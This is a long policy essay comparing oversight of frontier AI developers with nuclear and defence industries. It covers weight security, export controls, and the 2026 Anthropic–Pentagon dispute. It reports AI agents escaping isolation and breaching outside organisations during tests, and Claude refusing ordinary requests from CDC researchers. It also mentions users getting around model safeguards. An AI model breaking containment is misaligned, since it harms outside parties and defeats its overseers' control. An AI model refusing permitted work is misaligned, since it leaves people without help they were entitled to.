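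It would also match the depth of vetting to the employee's access. Most staff would need only checks of immigration status and government lists. People who test models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about foreign travel and contacts, and the few who could copy the weights would face something close to a clearance investigation. This approach resembles the graded rules for nuclear material, and it seems much better than excluding foreigners altogether, which would send some of the best researchers to competitors abroad.

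An AI company that wants classified contracts needs the same clearances as any defence contractor, but the government still doesn't vet most of its researchers. If a company does no classified work, nobody has to investigate its head, however important its technology.

In October 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, by Swan, Haberman and colleagues, reported that American officials believed an executive at one of the chipmaker's customers, who was close to Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and Reuters could not verify it (*Alice Huang, Chinese businesswoman tied to Nvidia CEO*, 2026). Nvidia's board opened an investigation but said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised trade secrets or national security information. People briefed on the surveillance said Jensen Huang had not received the warning that officials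 sometimes give Americans targeted by foreign spies. A security clearance would at least have obliged him to answer questions about his foreign contacts.

### Five levels of security for model weights

In 2024 the research institute RAND published a five-level scale for the security of model weights. Each level describes the attacker that a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
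|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's intelligence service on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

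RAND thought that no company could reach level 5 soon, and that doing so would probably take help from the government.

A developer can slow theft even if it cannot keep every intruder out. For example, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. If the weights take up two terabytes and the connection allows one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them, and somebody might notice in that time. Anthropic also requires a second person's approval before an employee can access the weights, a rule similar to the one weapons plants use for uranium.

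Developers tend to describe their security in their own terms. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a standard called ASL-3, which is meant to stop criminal groups but not the best-resourced states or the most sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale to recommend a security level for each dangerous ability a model might have, such as level 2 for help with biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments on the security of model weights in 11 companies' policies, but such commitments are little evidence of whether the security works.

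The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* (attacksurfaceai, 2026) puts the frontier developers at about RAND level 3. That is plausible, but it is one outsider's estimate, and no developer appears to have published an independent audit of its level. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, tests the most sensitive plants it regulates with mock assaults. Amodei wants binding standards for protecting model weights and regular simulated attacks on AI companies. European law already requires the largest developers to protect their models, and California requires them to publish how they do it.

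Strong protection for a model's weights is of limited use if outsiders can run the model through a contractor's login. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access that the company had given to an outside contractor, without needing to copy the weights.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare guarding model weights with keeping bomb material from terrorists. They consider it easy to fix known flaws in a company's computers, but hard to deal with insider threats without making everyone less productive. The insider problem is worse when companies are racing each other. A nuclear power company can spend an extra month on its fences without losing customers to a faster competitor, but Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

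### When the model gets out

OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to contain their models and were slow to notice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI realised that they were probably responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Later that month, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April.

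RAND's scale covers people who want to steal a model. A developer could score well on it and still have this problem, because a model that can run programs on the company's computers already has access to them, as an employee does.

### Who may use the model

American sanctions forbid most business with countries such as North Korea and Iran, so a developer must refuse customers there. Few other laws require it to turn customers away. OpenAI and Anthropic chose not to offer their services in China, and in 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by companies based in China or another unsupported country.

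Identity checks are also mainly voluntary. Since 2025 OpenAI has required some business customers to show an official identity document before they can use its most advanced models through its programming interface. A determined buyer can get around such checks. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on the answers. If the accusation is right, the ban made access less convenient but did not prevent it.

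Developers choose customers more carefully for the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a programme that gives verified security specialists more freedom to use its models for cyber work. It has also offered approved biology researchers a less restricted version of a model. These programmes make sense because a blanket ban would also hurt defenders and vaccine researchers. But the company that decides whom to trust earns money from each customer it approves, and a rejected laboratory has no court or agency to appeal to, unlike a scientist who fails the government's check for access to anthrax.

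Everyone else gets a model with safeguards, which users can sometimes bypass. That possibility led to the government's most drastic intervention so far.

### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to keep its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. It considered the problem narrow, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

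After a US order, Anthropic cut off all users' access to Mythos because it could not tell which of them were foreign. A US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). It lasted until 30 June.

Commerce had used its established power to require a licence for a particular export by sending the company a letter. Such letters usually concern specific buyers who might be involved in making weapons of mass destruction. A legal analysis in Just Security called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world, including those living in the United States.

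The settlement applied only to those two models, so Commerce could send another letter about the next one. That possibility gives developers a reason to learn more about their users. If Anthropic had known its customers' nationalities, it could have kept serving the Americans. But a chatbot company that collected every user's passport would hold very sensitive data, mostly about people who only want help with everyday tasks such as writing an email.

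### Chips and rented computers

The permanent export rules apply mainly to the chips that developers use for training. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China. This requirement binds server makers and chipmakers such as Nvidia. An American developer that buys chips for a data centre in Texas needs no licence.

The government has tightened and loosened these rules several times. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China. By May, according to records cited by Lau and colleagues, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the chip involved.

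Chinese companies could also rent chips that they couldn't buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres went up in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and how those countries became some of the largest importers of AI chips. A new rule on such rentals took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments.

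Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give companies based in China, or owned by a parent based there, more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to Macau and to other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is calculated for each chip in this way:

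performance = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100 chip does about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it counts as about 16,000 units. The limit is therefore 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000, or 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. This limit is low compared with the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that the largest American developers use for training.

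The rule also binds data centre owners. For example, a company in Malaysia that already has 1,000 of these chips needs an American licence to rent them all to a Singapore start-up with a Chinese parent, even though the chips never move. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before going ahead. Data centres that already serve such customers on a large scale have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or videos are exempt.

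American cloud companies have no general exemption, so the rule also applies to Google, which trains frontier models and rents out computers. A developer that owns no data centres abroad has much less to do to comply.

Nvidia had already set its own rule earlier in November, telling data centres that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could follow this rule and still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers. That is more than six times the government's limit, and sellers naturally prefer looser rules because stricter ones reduce their sales.

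The government's rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. It then supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress didn't pass it. BIS now says its 2023 rules already covered some of these rentals and wants companies that broke them to report themselves, though data centres could reasonably have relied on its earlier published advice.

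### No standing control on weights

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, existed on paper for a few months in early 2025. It would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer does not publish. It also directed cloud companies to be suspicious of customers from certain countries who wanted to train such a model.

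On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) adds that officials had been told not to enforce it. But the control on weights stayed in the regulations until the cloud rule of November 2026 deleted it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

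No general export control on weights has replaced it. A developer may still need a licence if a model gives a foreigner controlled information, if the customer is on a government blacklist, or if Commerce sends a letter like the one in June. A shipment of chips to China needs a licence, but a model trained on those chips may not, even though the model is much easier to send.

### When encryption was a weapon

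Even the withdrawn rule did not restrict published weights. A government that tried to restrict them would face a constitutional argument first made about encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can read them.

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a State Department licence. Officials generally approved only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French student with about 120 computers found a 40-bit key in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so the 128-bit keys sold to Americans had 2^88 times as many as the 40-bit keys.

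Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written called Snuffle, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the requirement restricted his freedom of speech. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech.

In May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld her decision in *Bernstein v. United States* by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence without clear standards, firm deadlines or prompt review by a court. The court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The decision therefore never became a binding precedent, although another appeals court ruled later that year, in *Junger v.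 Daley*, that the Constitution protects source code as speech.

Developers who publish weights can use some of this reasoning, but their case is weaker than Bernstein's. In 1999 the court stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and it expressly did not protect all software. Nobody can read ideas from several hundred billion numbers, so a court might treat weights as a machine rather than a text. Researchers would answer that they study published weights to learn how models work, and that a ban would stop them from sharing what they study.

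If weights do count as speech, a letter sent on a Friday afternoon with no detailed explanation would have much the same faults that the judges found in the encryption rules. A law that defined danger narrowly, set a deadline for officials and provided a quick hearing before a judge would have a better chance of surviving a court challenge.

The encryption controls also failed because foreign programmers could write good encryption themselves. Frontier models are harder to reproduce because training them takes enormous numbers of chips, so controls on weights could work for longer. But DeepSeek and Alibaba already publish the weights of capable models, and American export rules cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights.

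## Can a company decide how the state uses its technology?

The American government buys AI from the companies it regulates, and in 2026 it had a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of sale. A company might claim the power to refuse to sell to a government, to sell only on condition that the government avoids certain uses, or to keep the ability to switch the product off after delivery.

A nuclear weapons contractor can refuse the work, but if it takes the job, it has no say in how the government uses the warheads. DuPont was free to leave Hanford, and no law makes Bechtel bid for its next contract.

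Makers of other weapons have a little more leverage. Lockheed Martin controls much of the technical data for the F-35 fighter, so the Air Force depends on it for repairs, but the company can't decide where the pilots fly. A company that sells a service has more control over how it is used. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, his satellite internet network, to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. An AI developer can similarly cut off access when customers use a model on its servers, but loses that ability when it installs a copy on computers the customer controls.

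### The two uses Anthropic excluded

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public record of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin quotes emails and posts from both sides. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

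Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for a new platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

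Amodei defended the surveillance exclusion by arguing that the law was out of date. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He wanted the weapons exclusion because he thought current models were too unreliable. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

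Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, pointing out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

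At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night, allowing the use of its models on classified systems. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, and Sam Altman said the contract also reflected his company's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". A contract that mainly repeats existing law would not stop the government from buying Americans' data, which is already legal. OpenAI amended the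 wording after users and staff protested. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems.

### Two laws, two courts

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote that "we are very close here". No deal followed, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in San Francisco over one designation and in Washington over the other.

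Section 3252 of Title 10, the law at issue in the San Francisco case, defines the risk as coming from an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while Section 4713 of Title 41 covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot change or shut down a model the military has deployed, or see how the military uses it. The government did not dispute this. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section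 3252 covers secret sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she made her earlier order permanent and refused to delay it while the government considered an appeal.

The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On 8 April, during the war with Iran, they refused to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that they weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military gets its AI.

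On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that section 4713 depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence behind the decision included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential military operation would break its terms.

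The first piece of evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But the judges only had to decide whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, and a commander has good reason to worry about software that might refuse an order.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority's reading is hard to limit, since every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Under it, the Pentagon could designate OpenAI or Google a supply chain risk if it disliked one of those refusals.

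The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, because the appeals judges accepted that section 3252 requires a bad motive. They conflict on free speech, because Lin found retaliation and the appeals court rejected that claim. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. In mid-November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing and recorded no settlement (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

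### What officials announced and what the law allows

| Who uses Claude | What officials announced on 27 February | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Must stop within six months | The Pentagon may remove it |
| Contractors, in their work for the Pentagon | Must stop | The Pentagon may forbid it |
| Other federal agencies | Must stop | Lin blocked the order, but agencies may still choose other suppliers by ordinary means |
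| Contractors, in their other business | Must end all dealings with Anthropic | Lin blocked the order, and the government concedes that no statute supports it |

The most dangerous measure for Anthropic was the ban on Pentagon contractors doing business with it outside their Pentagon work. Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have Pentagon contracts, so the ban as Hegseth announced it could have shut Claude down for everyone. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

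### Thompson's prediction

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, wrote about the dispute the following weekend in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He argues that law depends on someone with the power to enforce it, and that nuclear weapons change who has that power, which is why the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. Thompson takes Amodei's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons literally. If AI becomes that powerful, he argues, a company that controls it and sets terms for the military is building a rival to the state. He thinks no government would tolerate that, so Anthropic would have to accept a subordinate position, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

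Thompson presents this as a prediction about how states behave. He does not want the government to destroy Anthropic, he says current models obviously do not rival the armed forces, and he calls Hegseth's measure extreme. But he also distrusts Amodei's judgement and would rather have the government hold such power than a company.

He may well be right about a model as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. But his argument would also apply to a developer that accepts every government demand, because that developer still has the weights and could change its mind. A government that believed in such a threat would want control over all frontier developers, and punishing one of them over two contract clauses would do very little to reduce the threat.

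Anthropic did not have much of a veto in February 2026, since the Pentagon signed with OpenAI the same day their talks collapsed. The Pentagon did depend on Claude for a while. Anthropic had been the only frontier developer with models on classified systems, and the military used them in the Iran war even after the talks ended, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Such dependence is a good reason to have several suppliers, which the Pentagon soon arranged.

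### Luckey and elected authority

Palmer Luckey founded Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. In a post that Thompson quotes, he asks whether elected leaders or "corporate executives" should regulate the military. He argues that someone has to interpret Anthropic's conditions, even though they may sound simple. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, for example, it is unclear whether they may protect a ship taking part in an attack. Luckey thinks people whom voters can remove should decide.

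Michael's account of the negotiations supports this argument. He says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a company's approval. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Thompson quotes a Semafor report that identifies the operation as the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

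The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made a similar case after Lin's ruling. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential software keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure the software will work when they need it.

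But someone also has to interpret "lawful", and in practice the executive branch's own lawyers usually do it, often in secret. Thompson acknowledges that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, has been aggressive and creative in reading surveillance law. Voters cannot remove a president over a programme they have never heard of. Thompson proposes that Congress pass new laws, which would be much better than relying on one company's contract, since a ban on buying Americans' data would bind the government whichever model it used. Congress has been slow to act, though, and until it does, Anthropic's two conditions restrict things that the law still allows.

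### Refusal, conditions and punishment

Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, so both sides agreed that Anthropic could refuse the work. They disagreed about whether it could attach conditions to a sale. Anthropic did not claim the power to switch Claude off and had no technical means to do so. A model that refuses a task because of its training is harder to classify, since the developer sets that limit before delivery but the customer may discover it only while using the model. The Pentagon already tests each model beforehand, which can reduce this risk.

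The government also didn't treat Claude like a nuclear weapon. It didn't try to take the weights, and it let the public keep using the model. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Lin thought this was inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage. Michael answered in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch software flaws. An official could reasonably want a company's help with that and not want its models in weapons, but it is much harder to explain why the same official would also call the company an adversary.

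If the Pentagon had only ended its contract, Anthropic would have lost at most $200 million. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 and between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but objected to the wider penalties. The Pentagon replied that ending its own contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors supplied. That is a fair point about defence work, but it doesn't justify a ban that extends to the contractors' unrelated business.

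On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He said its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two in the court record, and the Pentagon's case would be stronger if they applied to the military version of Claude.

### From a priority order to a board seat

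A government that can't agree on a contract with a company has other ways to get what it wants. The mildest is a priority order under the US Defense Production Act, which makes a company accept a defence order and fill it before its other work. The Pentagon routinely uses such orders for ordinary supplies, and in 2020 Trump used the Act to make General Motors build ventilators. A company that wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to a year.

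A priority order could put the Pentagon ahead of Anthropic's other customers for computing capacity, but it probably could not remove the two exclusions so easily. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may normally reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or if the order is for an item it does not supply. Anthropic could argue that its military terms had always contained the exclusions and that it had never sold a version of Claude for autonomous weapons. The government could reply that the Act also lets the President allocate services and facilities as he thinks necessary for defence. Hegseth never carried out his threat, so no court has ruled on the question.

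Compelled access goes further, because the company would have to hand over its weights or retrain its model. The closest precedent is from 2016, when the FBI got a court order for Apple to write software to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple argued that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. Anthropic could make the same free-speech argument about retraining Claude, and its researchers could still resign if a court ordered the work.

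The government can also become a part-owner. In 2025, it approved the sale of U.S. Steel to Japan's Nippon Steel on the condition that it receive a "golden share", which lets the President appoint a director and block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. It also took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat. A government director at an AI developer would learn about new models early, but the other directors could outvote that director unless the government also had a veto.

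### Truman and the steel mills

The last step is seizure. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills just before a strike, because he feared the army would run short of weapons. The companies' managers kept running the mills, but on the government's behalf.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power to seize the mills had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither gave it to him. Five years earlier, Congress had considered giving presidents this power in labour disputes and decided against it. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to take property, but the government admitted that it had not followed the Act's procedure, which it considered too slow. Congress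 let that power lapse in 1953.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the most influential part of the case. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it, and that it depends on the circumstances when Congress has been silent. Congress has passed no law on taking over AI developers, so it is uncertain whether a president could legally seize one. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for certain military goods, though lawyers would argue about whether an AI model counts as goods.

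*Youngstown* offers less protection against milder measures. Anthropic won on other grounds, but Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order to all the agencies violated the separation of powers. Lin relied on *Dalton v. Specter*, a 1994 case in which the Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay a fair price. Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares, which is more than the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. Copying the weights without taking over the company might cost less, but the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, so the government would probably owe compensation for the weights too.

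Some people nevertheless expect or want the state to take control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have its own project to build superhuman AI, with the companies working much like defence contractors. Ivo Daalder's proposal for state ownership would have a similar result if the government ran the laboratories as it runs its weapons plants. Either arrangement would remove the companies' veto over how the state uses their technology, which worries Thompson and Luckey. But the executive branch would own the models, use them and decide which uses were lawful, much as the Energy Department was owner, customer and supervisor at Rocky Flats.

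## Should frontier AI developers be bound as nuclear firms are?

Congress could leave frontier AI developers in private hands and still give them the duties of a nuclear company. The table compares what the United States now asks of each kind of firm. In the last column, "law" means a rule the developer must obey, "promise" means a commitment or practice it can drop, and "nothing" means it has neither.

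| Obligation | Weapons contractor | Civil nuclear licensee | Pathogen or chemical firm | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | Government contract | Licence before work starts | Registration for select agents, declarations for listed chemicals | Nothing |
| Staff vetting | Clearances, plus yearly reliability checks for the riskiest jobs | Company checks under federal rules, drug tests | FBI check for access to select agents | Promise: company screening |
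| Ownership | Review of foreign influence | Limits on foreign reactor owners, eased for 37 countries | FBI check on majority owners of select agent firms | Nothing, unless the work is classified |
| Secrecy | Weapon designs secret from creation | Enrichment secrets and security plans | Few limits on publishing methods | Promise: company guards its own weights |
| Customers | The government | Export permission for goods and know-how | Registered buyers for select agents, trade limits on listed chemicals | Law: sanctions and export controls |
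| Inspection | Federal officials on site | NRC inspectors, some of them permanent | Unannounced visits for select agents, treaty inspectors for chemicals | Promise: embedded evaluators, hired auditors |
| Liability | Government indemnity | Compulsory insurance and a shared pool | Ordinary lawsuits | Law: ordinary lawsuits |
| Control over use | None after delivery | Company's choice within its licence | Ban on use as weapons | Promise: company's usage policy |
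| Public pressure | Boycotts and investor bans, with little effect | Peer grades that affect insurance | Trade associations that back some rules | Promise: pledges to staff and customers |

The two entries marked "law" are rules for American companies in general. Frontier developers also have a few specific duties, mostly under state laws on safety plans and incident reports, but these duties fit none of the rows. The table would mark inspection and the protection of weights as "law" for the EU, and permission to launch a chatbot as "law" for China.

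### Daalder's double standard

Daalder finds this gap absurd. He complained, the week Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, that household cleaning supplies face stricter rules than AI. He compared AI with nuclear weapons, which companies may not own; civil nuclear technology, which is subject to licensing and international inspection; and drugs, which manufacturers must test in years of trials before selling.

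These comparisons support different rules. The ban on private bombs is an argument for state ownership, which Daalder favours, but companies own reactors and drugs and sell their products with permission. He would prefer the European Union to buy Anthropic because he trusts its commitment to safety. At its listing price, Anthropic would cost several times the EU's annual budget, and the US government would be very unlikely to allow the sale. The purchase would also leave OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI racing each other. Daalder himself says that restraint by one company gives the advantage to a less careful one, which is a good argument for rules that bind every developer but a poor one for buying one of them.

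A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Releasing a model doesn't kill people immediately, but others may later use it to do great harm. Voters choose the president, Congress can remove him, and officers may refuse an illegal order. A chief executive answers to investors and a board that can dismiss him, but when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he was back within five days. These weaker checks are a strong reason to give someone outside the company a say over releases, though not necessarily all the powers of a nuclear regulator.

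### Amodei's two stages

Amodei thinks today's models are best compared with cars, aircraft and drugs. He wants compulsory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over a model, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Only these dangers would justify blocking or withdrawing a model.

Aviation regulators can approve an unsafe aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each type of aircraft before it carries passengers, but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the type for 20 months. The power to withdraw approval is valuable because the first decision may be wrong, but nobody can withdraw an AI model from use once its weights are public.

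Amodei's second stage would begin if AI systems came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", which he describes as a threat to humanity and not just to public safety. He gives severe biological risks as an example, because attackers have a large advantage over defenders. He does not say which stricter rules he would want then, or who would decide that this stage had begun.

Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, so a second stage of regulation that needs a new law might come too late. Congress could instead write both stages into one law, with the stricter rules applying automatically once a test shows that a model has an ability specified in the law. Similarly, a nuclear company moves into Category I when it acquires enough plutonium.

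### A technology with general uses

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, written in March during the dispute over Claude, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) accepts that private companies are not ideal guardians of superhuman AI, but thinks the Pentagon is no better. Ben Thompson had compared AI with the nuclear bomb, whereas Patel compares it with industrialisation, which had thousands of uses throughout the economy. He argues that free societies regulated particular uses of it that could serve as weapons, rather than letting governments requisition factories. Web Directions' summary of the essay gives cyberattacks and bioweapons as the modern examples.

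Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn similarly argue in AI Frontiers that a country with more physics PhDs can also build weapons of mass destruction more easily, yet nobody regulates degrees like weapons. They would rather improve the bodies that already oversee medicines, aircraft and telecommunications.

Industrial history supports Patel less than he suggests. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state responded with rules on how to build and inspect boilers, and other states followed. Boilers were among the most general-purpose machines of their time, and inspectors cared more about the boiler's pressure than about what the factory made.

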